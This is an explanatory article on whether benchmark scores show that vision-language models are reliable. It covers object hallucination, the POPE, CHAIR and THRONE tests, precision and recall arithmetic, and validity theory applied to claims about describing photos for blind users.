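# Do benchmark scores show that a vision-language model is reliable?

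## Vision-language models, their tests and two meanings of reliability

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can show it a photograph of a boat and ask how many people are on it, upload a receipt and ask for the total, or ask for a description of an image. Developers compare VLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. A benchmark score describes a model's answers to those particular questions, but users mostly want to know whether they can trust what it writes about their own pictures. A VLM with good scores can still describe things that are not in the image.

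### From picture to text

Most current VLMs use a small network to connect a vision encoder, which turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), to a language model, which writes the answer. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces how developers settled on this design after trying several others. Saving computation is probably one reason. Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* that connecting an existing encoder to an existing language model often takes less computing than training both from scratch.

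*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes how the encoder processes an image. The encoder first cuts the image into small squares, or patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder then flattens each patch into a row of numbers and multiplies that row by a learned matrix to get a vector. Finally, a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, adjusts each vector using all the others, so the vector for a red patch can carry information about the traffic light around it.

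The connecting network converts these vectors into visual tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model handles its input; in text it is a word or a piece of one. In Qwen 2.5 VL, a family of open models, the visual tokens go into the language model's context alongside the text tokens, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes. They usually come before the question. Each token in such a model can draw only on the tokens before it, so with this order the model's internal version of the picture is the same whatever the user asks, as *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out. The model has to pick out the relevant part of the picture later, while it processes the question and writes its answer.

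The writing goes one token at a time. The language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the context and repeats. If v stands for the visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the text, the probability of the whole text is a product:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

### Answers that the picture does not support

Every factor in that product depends on both the image and the words so far, but the formula does not fix how much each counts. The words alone are often enough for a good guess. For example, "fork" is a likely continuation of "a plate of food with broccoli and a", even without the image. A language prior is an expectation of this kind, learned from text, that lets a model guess without the image.

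The fork example comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), in which a captioning model mentioned a fork when describing a picture of a plate of broccoli with no fork in it. To find the source of such errors, the researchers trained two more models. One predicted objects from the image alone, and for this picture it predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone, and its most likely next word was "fork".

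An object hallucination is a statement that an image contains an object when it does not. Leaving an object out does not count, since nobody expects a caption to list everything. Getting an object's color wrong is an attribute error, which some researchers also call a hallucination, though not an object hallucination. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes text that contradicts the image from text that contradicts established knowledge. Its example of the second kind, a factual error, is a model that identifies the Louvre in a photograph as the Egyptian pyramids. A reader can catch an object hallucination by looking at the image, but catching the factual error also requires recognizing the Louvre.

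Early VLMs tended to describe common objects that weren't in the image. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) tested four of these models and found that roughly half of the invented objects in each image were among the ten most frequent objects in the photo collection behind much of the models' training data. The models were also more likely to invent an object that often appears with one in the picture, such as a mouse or keyboard when the picture showed a laptop.

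The encoder does not always capture the image clearly, so a weak language prior does more damage than it otherwise would. *Watch Closely* (2025) lists poor perception, especially of small objects, and over-reliance on language priors as the main causes of object hallucination. It also notes that the image makes up a smaller share of the context as the answer gets longer. An early mistake also becomes part of the context for the rest of the answer.

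Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often each part is at fault. They asked two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the color, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used a small classifier to test whether the visual tokens already contained the right answer. For example, if a model calls a red traffic light green, the classifier checks whether the tokens covering the light point more strongly to "red" than to other colors. By this estimate, the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. *NoLan* (2026) reports a similar result for an older LLaVA model, whose encoder alone could tell with high accuracy whether an object was present in cases the full model got wrong. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because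 the models are small, the questions are simple, and a classifier can pick up unrelated cues. But it is hard to attribute most of these errors to the encoder.

### Three test formats

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions among the formats that researchers use to study hallucination.

A yes/no probe asks whether a named object is in an image, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The tester gets a list of the objects in each image, either from human annotators or from software that labels image regions, and adds questions about absent objects. The tester then scores each reply by looking for the word "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues, who built POPE, a widely used test of this kind, acknowledge that models occasionally reply with neither.

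Multiple-choice tests offer several answers, and the score is the share of questions on which the model picks the one in the answer key. Vo describes large suites in this format, including MMMU, which sets college-level problems with diagrams, tables and photographs. Multiple-choice and yes/no tests are both easy to score, but *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that habits unrelated to the picture can affect the results, such as a tendency to answer "yes" or to favor a particular option.

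In a free description, the model gets a picture and an instruction such as "Describe the image", with no hint about what to look for. This is close to how people use a VLM but harder to score. One method extracts the objects mentioned in the text and compares them with the objects known to be in the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues applied it to the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", written for a picture without a bench. One of the three objects in the caption is invented, so its hallucination score is one third. The method needs a good list of synonyms, so that a "player" is counted as a person, and must handle compounds, so that a "hot dog" is not counted as a dog.

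An older approach measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote, but it can give an incorrect caption the higher score. On CIDEr, a common measure of this type, the incorrect caption with the bench scored 0.87, while one that correctly described a woman talking on a cell phone scored 0.54. Rohrbach and colleagues tried three measures, and two of them, including CIDEr, gave the incorrect caption the higher score. Many newer tests use a second language model to grade the description, and that model can also make mistakes.

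### What the score counts

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing. The chance level is 50% on yes/no questions with equally many yes and no answers, and 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. Tasks that ask for a free description have no such simple baseline.

For yes/no probes, researchers usually also report precision, recall and the F-score. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 about objects that are present and 100 about objects that are absent.

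| | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 90 | 30 |
| Model answers "no" | 10 | 70 |

The model answers 90 + 70 = 160 of the 200 questions correctly, an accuracy of 80%. Precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall, the share of the objects present that it confirms, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The F-score (in full, the F1 score) combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 81.8%.

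The hallucinations are the 30 wrong "yes" answers, and neither accuracy nor the F-score shows them directly. A more cautious model might answer "yes" for only 70 of the present objects and only 10 of the absent ones. Its accuracy would also be 80%, and it would hallucinate a third as often, but its F-score would be lower, at 77.8%, because it would miss more of the present objects.

A model can also get a decent-looking F-score without using the picture. If it answers "yes" every time, its recall is 100%, its precision and accuracy are 50%, and its F-score is 66.7%. Li and colleagues recorded these figures for a 2023 model, MultiModal-GPT, in two of their three test settings. For this reason they also report the share of "yes" answers, which was 100% in both of those settings.

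Chance level assumes that a guesser learns nothing from the question, but questions can reveal a lot about the answer. The best-known early example is a visual question answering dataset from 2015, for which people wrote questions while looking at the pictures. People who do that ask about a clock tower mainly when they can see one. *Making the V in VQA Matter*, by Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), reported that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" gave an accuracy of 87%. Zhang and colleagues had already balanced yes/no questions about clipart scenes by having people edit a scene until the answer changed. Photographs cannot be edited this way, so Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 similar photographs for each question and asked them to pick one where the question still made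 sense but the answer was different. The enlarged dataset had about 1.1 million pairs of images and questions. A model that received only the question, trained on the original data, scored 48.21% on the original test and 41.40% on the balanced one. Answering "yes" to everything would have scored only 24.04%, so balancing reduced the language priors but did not remove them. The best model with access to the images dropped from 60.36% to 54.22%. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable second picture, for example because bananas that are not yellow are rare.

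### Reliability of a model, repeatability of a test

Engineers and test designers both use the word "reliability", for different things, and the literature on VLMs has inherited both uses.

To an engineer, reliability is a property of a system. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, adopts an international standard's definition of a reliable item as one that does its job without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues go further and ask whether a system behaves the same way when someone repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes in conditions, whether its stated confidence matches its success, and how much harm its failures do. They write about AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, but their objection to relying on accuracy alone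 also applies to VLMs. For example, two models can each misread one receipt in ten, but the user of a model that fails only on faded print can check just the faded receipts by hand, while the user of one that fails at random has to check them all.

Test designers use "reliability" to describe scores. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018), a guide from the testing organization ETS, defines it as how consistent scores are across occasions of testing, editions of the test and the people who mark it. Yan and colleagues apply this meaning to hallucination benchmarks. They run a benchmark twice with different random seeds, then run a reworded version, and calculate how well the models' scores agree. Calling a benchmark reliable in this sense does not imply that any model tested on it is reliable.

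Using separate words for the two meanings avoids confusion. A model's reliability is how dependably, under stated conditions of use, it gives correct answers that the image supports and declines to answer when it cannot. A test's repeatability is how consistently it gives the same result when someone reruns or rewords it. A model that says "yes" to every question will score 50% on a balanced yes/no test every time, so the result is perfectly repeatable even though the model is unreliable.

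A repeatable score can also be wrong in the same way every time. Lee and Harris (2025) note in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that bias in a test can lower its validity, meaning how well the evidence supports a given interpretation of the score, without changing how consistent the scores are. For example, a benchmark with mistakes in its answer key will mark the same correct answers wrong on every run.

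## Stating what the score is supposed to show

Whether a score is valid depends on the conclusion someone draws from it. Suppose a vision-language model scores 95% on yes/no questions about objects in photos, and its developer concludes that it is safe for describing photos to blind users. The score measures one-word answers to prepared questions, but the conclusion is about whole descriptions of photos outside the test, for people who cannot look at the picture to check. An evaluator therefore begins by stating the conclusion precisely enough that evidence could prove it wrong. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, also starts by identifying the exact claim.

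### The claim in detail

"Safe for describing photos" leaves almost everything unspecified. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) recommends describing the test and the intended use under the same headings: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Adapted to this example, the comparison might look like this.

| | In the benchmark | In the claim |
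|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | One version of the model, with the benchmark's instructions | An app built on the model, with its own instructions and later updates |
| Images | Photos from a public collection | Photos that blind people take, some of them blurred or badly framed |
| Kind of answer | "Yes" or "no" about a named object | A description several sentences long |
| Errors | A wrong "yes" or a wrong "no" | Invented objects, misread labels, missed hazards |
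| Rate | 5% of questions | Not stated |

These differences are easy to miss because the everyday words "the model" and "photos" fit both columns. An app that shrinks each photo before processing it is a different system from the one in the benchmark, even if the product name is the same.

The types of error also need to be specified, because accuracy counts invented objects and missed objects alike. On a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, a model with 95% accuracy may have hallucinated none of the absent objects or as many as 10% of them.

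A testable version of the claim might be "When version 3 of the app, with its standard settings, describes photos that blind users take at home, at most one description in 100 contains an invented object or a misread label." Someone has to choose the figure of one in 100 by deciding how much error the users can tolerate, because the benchmark cannot supply it. That depends partly on what the photos show, since a mistake about a medicine bottle matters more than one about a sunset.

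### Why a test is not valid in itself

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of constructs, their term for qualities such as anxiety that nobody can measure directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, concluded: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. Reporting that correlation requires no further evidence, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety does. A critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat when they fail. In the example, the scores also agree with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but have almost no relation to career aims or social class,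 which makes anxiety the better explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations between a construct, other constructs and observable behavior a nomological network.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), also located validity in what the scores mean, and extended it to the actions people take because of them. He described two ways an interpretation can go wrong. First, the test can be too narrow. A benchmark with no questions about printed text, for example, leaves out much of what a blind user needs from a photo. Second, something irrelevant can raise or lower the scores. Some questions, like those about clock towers, are too easy because people wrote them while looking at the pictures, and a model that recognizes an object can be marked wrong because it replies with a sentence that the scoring software cannot interpret.

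*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) gives a procedure for checking whether a test score supports a conclusion. The evaluator sets out the argument that leads from the answers to the conclusion, with all its assumptions, and then checks whether the argument is complete and each assumption plausible. This approach suits VLMs well because people use the same benchmark score to support very different claims, though some theorists still treat validity as a property of the test itself.

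### Validity in AI benchmarks

Computer scientists came to these ideas later. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argued that many harms from automated systems come from a mismatch between a construct and the way the system measures it. One example they gave was Universal Credit, a British benefits system that measured monthly income by adding up the wages a person received in one month from the date of the claim. Someone whose employer paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The payments were real, but adding them together overstated the person's monthly income.

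Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticized broad claims about benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The researchers compared this museum with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos that one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. They accept that such benchmarks are useful, but argue that no finite collection can represent "visual understanding" in general.

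*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to judge how much evidence a claim needs. It distinguishes a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. If an AI system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately, that is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which is a criterion, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which is a construct. The wider the gap between what the test measured and what the claim is about, the stronger the evidence has to be. For the VLM, the claim "it is trustworthy" therefore needs much stronger evidence than the claim "it will do about as well on more questions of this kind", which is close to what the benchmark measured.

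Benchmark developers often don't establish what their scores show. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks, selected from 46,114 articles at six leading conferences. They accepted benchmarks that use images. Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, though 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence or argument that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because agreement between two reviewers coding the same articles was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

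*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further than this review, which it cites, when it calls many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues counted what developers reported, and a benchmark without published evidence of validity may still measure something well. When they applied their own checklist to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they judged it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They were less satisfied with the inference from math problems to "logical reasoning". Salaudeen and colleagues similarly argue that a test too narrow for a broad claim can still support a modest one. Bean and colleagues' review does show that an evaluator should not assume that a benchmark's developers have checked its validity.

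### From the score to the use

The argument for the photo app goes from the observed score to the expected score on similar questions, then to an ability, and finally to behavior in use.

The 95% comes from a sample of questions, so whether it would hold for similar questions depends on how the developers chose the sample, whether it is large enough, and whether the model met the questions in training. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a math competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Models also did significantly worse on a new set of problems similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the original problems, or close copies, had appeared in their training data. If the object benchmark uses photos from a single collection, its score is evidence about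 more photos from that collection, but only weak evidence about others.

Next, the developer attributes the score to an ability, such as recognizing objects in photos. The usual statistical evidence, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), is that scores on different tests of the same ability rise and fall together across models and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities. But *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out that models may do well on several tests simply because they are large and had plenty of training data, so scores could rise and fall together even if the tests don't measure the same ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) therefore asks researchers to support claims about abilities with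 a network of predictions, as Cronbach and Meehl did. For example, a model that answers by recognizing objects should do much worse when the evaluator removes the image.

*Behavior in use.* A model's ability to recognize objects does not establish how the app will behave, because nearly every row of the table changes at this point. The evidence has to come from counting the relevant errors in descriptions of photos like the users' own. Reynolds describes vendors of legal research tools who skipped this testing and advertised their products as avoiding hallucinations because the products drew on trusted legal sources. When Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

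Good evidence for each step of an argument may not add up to good evidence for its conclusion. Reynolds shows this with an invented legal example. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant documents. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from an app that finds its own documents. These results don't show that the reviewed drafts are nearly always right, because neither study measured how often the app misses relevant cases. If the app overlooks a decisive court case on 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission, a fifth of the final documents are defective even though both percentages are true.

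The numbers can mislead even when both studies cover the same systems and drafts. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors on average, but the systems with the best benchmark scores mostly make the kind that reviewers miss. The average then overstates how well review works for those systems. A photo app that relies on sighted volunteers to correct its descriptions could have the same problem if better models make more believable mistakes.

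An evaluator can also skip much of the chain by testing the finished app on photos from its intended users. Reynolds calls this replacement. A good result would support using that version of the app for those photos, whether or not the model has a general ability to recognize objects. It would not make the benchmark better evidence for other uses.

### How errors add up in a long answer

A description makes many claims, and one false claim can be enough to mislead. If each claim is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent of one another, the probability that all n claims are right is

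p × p × … × p = pⁿ

With p = 0.95, a description with 10 claims is entirely right about 60% of the time, and one with 20 claims about 36%. For at most one description in 100 to contain an error, as in the testable claim above, each claim in a 10-claim description would need to be right about 99.9% of the time.

Mistakes are rarely independent. A dark photo can cause several at once, and an early mistake can lead the model to make others that fit it. Suppose the model is right about 99% of its claims on 90% of photos, but only 59% on the other 10%, which are badly lit. Its overall accuracy per claim is still 95%. The table gives the share of descriptions that are entirely right in this case, with independent errors and the opposite extreme for comparison.

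| Claims per description | Independent errors | Errors mostly in one photo in ten | All claims right or wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 81% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% | 95% |

Clustering keeps the average at one mistake for every 20 claims but concentrates the mistakes in fewer descriptions. More descriptions are entirely right, and the rest contain more mistakes on average. A 10-claim description of a badly lit photo contains about four. The mix of photos also matters more. If half of a user's photos are badly lit, accuracy per claim falls to 79%, and only about 45% of 10-claim descriptions are entirely right. In principle, mistakes could also be spread more evenly than they would be by chance. If every 20-claim description contained exactly one mistake, none would be entirely right.

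The developers choose which objects a yes/no test asks about, but the model chooses which objects to mention in a description, so p may be higher or lower than the benchmark's 95%. An evaluator therefore cannot put the 95% straight into the formula.

### What narrow tests can do

Narrow tests are useful because they are cheap to run, give much the same result each time, and test different models under the same conditions. Raji and colleagues write that before the face recognition program FERET began in 1993, few developers reported results on a common set of images, so nobody could make an informed comparison between their systems. In speech recognition and machine translation, shared tests let researchers check their progress every hour instead of twice a year.

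A low score can also be more informative than a high one. If a model gets 60% on balanced yes/no questions about large objects in clear photos, only ten points above chance, it is unlikely to describe blurred photos dependably. The evaluator should still rule out a fault in the test. Cronbach and Meehl noted that when a prediction fails, any link in the reasoning behind it may be wrong. For example, the model may simply have answered in a form that the scoring software did not recognize.

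Salaudeen and colleagues cite research showing that a new training method or model design that raises scores on several tasks usually helps on new tasks too. So a developer choosing between two models for the photo app, and knowing nothing else about them, has good reason to pick the one with the higher scores.

But improvement across models is weak evidence of how often any one of them is wrong. Suppose three models score 85%, 90% and 95% on the object benchmark, and 60%, 50% and 40% of their descriptions contain an error. The benchmark ranks the models correctly, and its scores correlate perfectly with their error rates. If the error rates were 6%, 5% and 4% instead, the ranking and the correlation would be the same. Correlation depends on how the models differ from one another, so it can't show whether an app is wrong 40% of the time or 4% of the time. Finding that out requires counting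 the errors in the app's descriptions.

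## Comparing yes/no answers with free descriptions

The photo app's developer has a score on yes/no questions but wants to make a claim about descriptions, so the evaluator should check whether a model that does well in one format also does well in the other. The main evidence that it may not comes from *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 VLMs in both formats. LLaVA-v1.5 answered yes/no questions about objects much better than an earlier version did, but a larger share of the objects in its descriptions were not in the image. The strength of this evidence depends on how each test counts mistakes.

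### CHAIR counts invented objects in captions

The method that gave the caption with the imaginary bench a score of one third is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach and colleagues defined two versions, one for objects and one for whole captions:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

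Lower scores are better for both CHAIRᵢ and CHAIRₛ. Suppose a model writes ten captions that mention four objects each, and two of the 40 objects are invented. CHAIRᵢ is 5% regardless of which captions contain the mistakes, but CHAIRₛ is 10% if both are in the same caption and 20% if they are in different ones.

Both versions need a list of what each photo contains, and most researchers take it from Microsoft COCO, a collection of 328,000 everyday photos. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) had eight paid workers check each photo and counted a type of object as present if any of them marked it. Later workers removed the false marks. CHAIR uses the 80 categories in COCO's standard labels, and Rohrbach and colleagues added to each photo's list any objects that people mentioned when captioning it. COCO's category is "dining table", so its labels miss the coffee tables and side tables that people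 call "tables" in captions, while the captions leave out many labeled objects. Using either source alone made the measured hallucination rates too high.

In the 2018 tests, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained an invented object, depending on the model. Training a model to score well on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, often increased the share of captions with an invented object. For a model called TopDown, this training raised that share from 8.4% to 13.6% while raising the CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2.

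CHAIR finds objects by matching words, which works better for one-sentence captions than for the long descriptions that newer models write. Kaul and colleagues give the example of "toilet seat", which CHAIR counts as a chair because it lists "seat" as a synonym. In another example, a model describes a fruit stall and adds that the display would appeal to shoppers. CHAIR counts "shoppers" as a claim that there are people in the photo.

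### POPE asks about chosen objects

Li and colleagues designed POPE, the yes/no test, partly to avoid these problems. They took 500 COCO photos with more than three labeled objects and wrote six questions about each, three about objects in the photo and three about absent ones. They chose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three versions of the test:

- *Random:* any category that is not in the photo.
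- *Popular:* the categories that are most common in the whole collection but missing from this photo.
- *Adversarial:* the missing categories that most often appear together with the objects in this photo.

For a photo of a laptop on a desk, the random version might ask about a giraffe, the popular version about a car and the adversarial version about a computer mouse. The table shows how much the choice of version affects the results for InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested. The last column is the false-alarm rate, the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers "yes". It follows from the other two columns because half of the questions are about absent objects.

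| Absent objects | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7% | 93.9% | 16% |
| Popular | 81.4% | 93.9% | 31% |
| Adversarial | 74.4% | 93.3% | 45% |

The model recognized the objects that were present equally well each time. Its accuracy dropped by 14 points only because the absent objects became more plausible. A POPE score therefore means little unless the developer also reports which version produced it.

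### THRONE checks a description for every category

Kaul and colleagues wanted to score free descriptions with a method that captures their meaning better than word matching does. They gave each VLM the 5,000 photos in COCO's 2017 validation set, each with the instruction "Describe this image in detail."

A separate language model then reads the description, without seeing the photo, and answers yes or no to whether the description implies that a given object is there. It does this for all 80 categories, for a total of 400,000 questions per VLM. Since a language model can misread a text, Kaul and colleagues used three versions of an open model, FLAN-T5, and asked each question in three wordings. They kept a judgment only if all nine answers agreed. For most of the VLMs, this excluded 2% to 4% of the judgments.

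If all nine answers are "yes" but the object is absent according to COCO's labels, the description contains a false object. Precision and recall work as they do for yes/no probes, with a mention in the description counting as a "yes". Kaul and colleagues calculate both in two ways. The pooled figures combine all the judgments, so common categories such as people have the most influence. The class-wise figures average the precision and recall calculated for each category, so toasters count as much as people.

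They combine class-wise precision and recall into an F-score that gives precision more weight, because they care more about false objects than about omissions. The general formula is

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, the Fβ score is the ordinary F1 score. THRONE uses β = 0.5. A model with 79.9% precision and 65.3% recall then scores 1.25 × 79.9 × 65.3 ÷ (0.25 × 79.9 + 65.3) = 76.5, compared with an F1 score of 71.9.

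Human reviewers checked the judgments on a sample of 165 descriptions. From this, Kaul and colleagues estimated that THRONE misjudges 4.3% of objects and CHAIR 8.8%. Many of THRONE's mistakes came from COCO's definitions. For example, COCO's TV category includes computer monitors, but a language model will mark a TV as absent when the description mentions a monitor. The reviewers also looked at 71 false objects in 90 of the descriptions and found that 69 were inventions and two were understandable mix-ups between similar objects.

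### Better answers, worse descriptions

Kaul and colleagues compared version 1.5 of LLaVA, a family of open VLMs, with their own reproduction of version 1.3. Both use language models with about 7 billion parameters.

| | LLaVA-v1.3 | LLaVA-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| POPE F1 score | 73.0 | 86.1 |
| POPE precision | 58.0% | 81.9% |
| POPE recall | 98.4% | 90.8% |
| Class-wise precision of descriptions | 79.9% | 69.9% |
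| Class-wise recall of descriptions | 65.3% | 56.4% |
| Median length of descriptions, in characters | 532 | 509 |

Version 1.5 had better POPE scores than version 1.3, but about 30% of the objects in its descriptions were false, averaged over categories, compared with 20% for version 1.3. Its descriptions weren't longer and covered fewer of the objects in the photos, so attempting more doesn't explain its higher error rate.

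The POPE figures suggest that version 1.5 improved mostly because it was less biased toward answering "yes". If half of the questions were about absent objects, version 1.3 wrongly answered "yes" to about 71% of those, and version 1.5 to about 20%. The developers had added standard question-answering datasets to the training data for version 1.5, which may have helped. But a bias toward "yes" does little harm in a description, because nobody is asking about absent objects. Reducing it can therefore raise the POPE score a lot without making the descriptions any better.

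Across all 11 models, Kaul and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.2 between THRONE and POPE. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. POPE-C, an expanded version of POPE that includes questions about all 80 categories for every photo, had a correlation of 0.4 with THRONE.

These correlations are very imprecise because they come from only 11 models. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly −0.5 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.2 and −0.3 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.4. Even these intervals depend on the models being independent, and several are versions of one another. The data are compatible with both no relation and a fairly strong one, but they make it unlikely that the two tests rank models almost identically. Both correlations are positive, so Kaul and colleagues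 go too far when they write in their abstract that the two forms of hallucination are often anti-correlated.

That statement is based partly on three pairs of models, each a model and its successor. In general, the successors did better on POPE and slightly worse on THRONE. But the THRONE score fell by less than one point for two of the pairs (from 68.7 to 68.1 and from 75.5 to 75.2), and only the LLaVA pair had a large drop, from 76.5 to 66.8.

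That drop did not recur when Kaul and colleagues repeated THRONE on about 5,000 photos from Objects365, a collection with a larger set of categories that the models had not trained on. LLaVA-v1.5 did slightly better there than version 1.3, with a class-wise precision of 53.9% against 52.6%, and came second among the 11 models, up from ninth on COCO. Kaul and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.900 between the two sets of THRONE results, but they left out one model as an outlier, probably LLaVA-v1.5. With all 11 models, their published scores give a correlation of about 0.7. So the best-known example of a model giving better yes/no answers but worse descriptions may partly reflect how that model describes COCO photos in particular.

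The models are also old, dating from 2023 and early 2024, and far larger and better ones have replaced them. The LLaVA pair is still a useful counterexample, because one clear case is enough to disprove the idea that a higher POPE score always comes with more accurate descriptions.

### How the choice of questions changes precision

Kaul and colleagues found that LLaVA-v1.5's precision was 81.9% on POPE but 58.7% on POPE-C. The form of the questions was the same, but the mix was different. Half of POPE's questions are about objects in the photo. *Adapting Dense Vision-Language Relationships for Multi-label Classification with Partial Label* (2026) reports that a COCO photo contains 2.9 of the 80 object categories on average. If a tester asks about all 80, the correct answer is "yes" for only 3.6% of the questions.

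Let π be the prevalence, the share of questions about objects that are present. Let h be the hit rate, which is another name for recall, and f the false-alarm rate. Correct "yes" answers then make up πh of all questions and false ones (1 − π)f, so

precision = πh ÷ (πh + (1 − π)f)

On POPE, π is 0.5 and LLaVA-v1.5's hit rate is 0.908, so its precision of 0.819 implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.20. If π fell to 0.036 and both rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 0.15, because false alarms about the many absent objects would far outnumber hits on the few present ones.

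The measured precision of 58.7% is much higher than that. Solving the formula for f gives

f = h × π ÷ (1 − π) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

On POPE-C, LLaVA-v1.5 has a hit rate of 0.857, which implies that it says "yes" to about 2.3% of all absent categories (its false-alarm rate). On POPE, it says "yes" to 20% of the absent objects it is asked about. POPE's absent objects are much harder than average because in two of its three versions they are selected to be plausible. Its photos are also busier than most. Many POPE-C questions are easy, such as whether there is a zebra in a kitchen.

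Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. They are right about the share of the model's "yes" answers that are false, which is 18% on POPE and 41% on POPE-C. But POPE overestimates how likely the model is to be wrong about an absent category picked at random. A developer can honestly report either error rate, so the evaluator needs to know which one the claim depends on.

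The same numbers give a rough count of false objects per photo. With 2.9 categories present and a hit rate of 0.857, LLaVA-v1.5 correctly answers "yes" about 2.5 times per photo. If those are 58.7% of its "yes" answers, it answers "yes" about 4.2 times in total, and about 1.7 of those answers are false. Lin and colleagues report a higher average of 3.5 categories per photo for their whole collection, which has 91 object types. That average gives about 2.1 false objects per photo. The calculation assumes that 58.7% is a pooled precision, which is likely because Kaul and colleagues label their class-wise figures and this one has no such label.

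Applying the same method to the pooled figures for the descriptions makes it possible to compare the two formats directly.

| Estimated false objects per photo | LLaVA-v1.3 | LLaVA-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When asked about all 80 categories | 34 | 1.7 |
| In a free description | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Version 1.3 answers "yes" for nearly half of the categories, whatever the photo shows, but rarely mentions an absent object in a free description. Version 1.5 is about 20 times better at rejecting absent objects and somewhat worse at describing. The figures for descriptions are probably too low, because THRONE discards judgments on which the nine answers disagree. For version 1.3, it discards 2.4% of the judgments, or about two categories per description. Using a simple majority instead raises that version's figure from 0.5 to 0.6.

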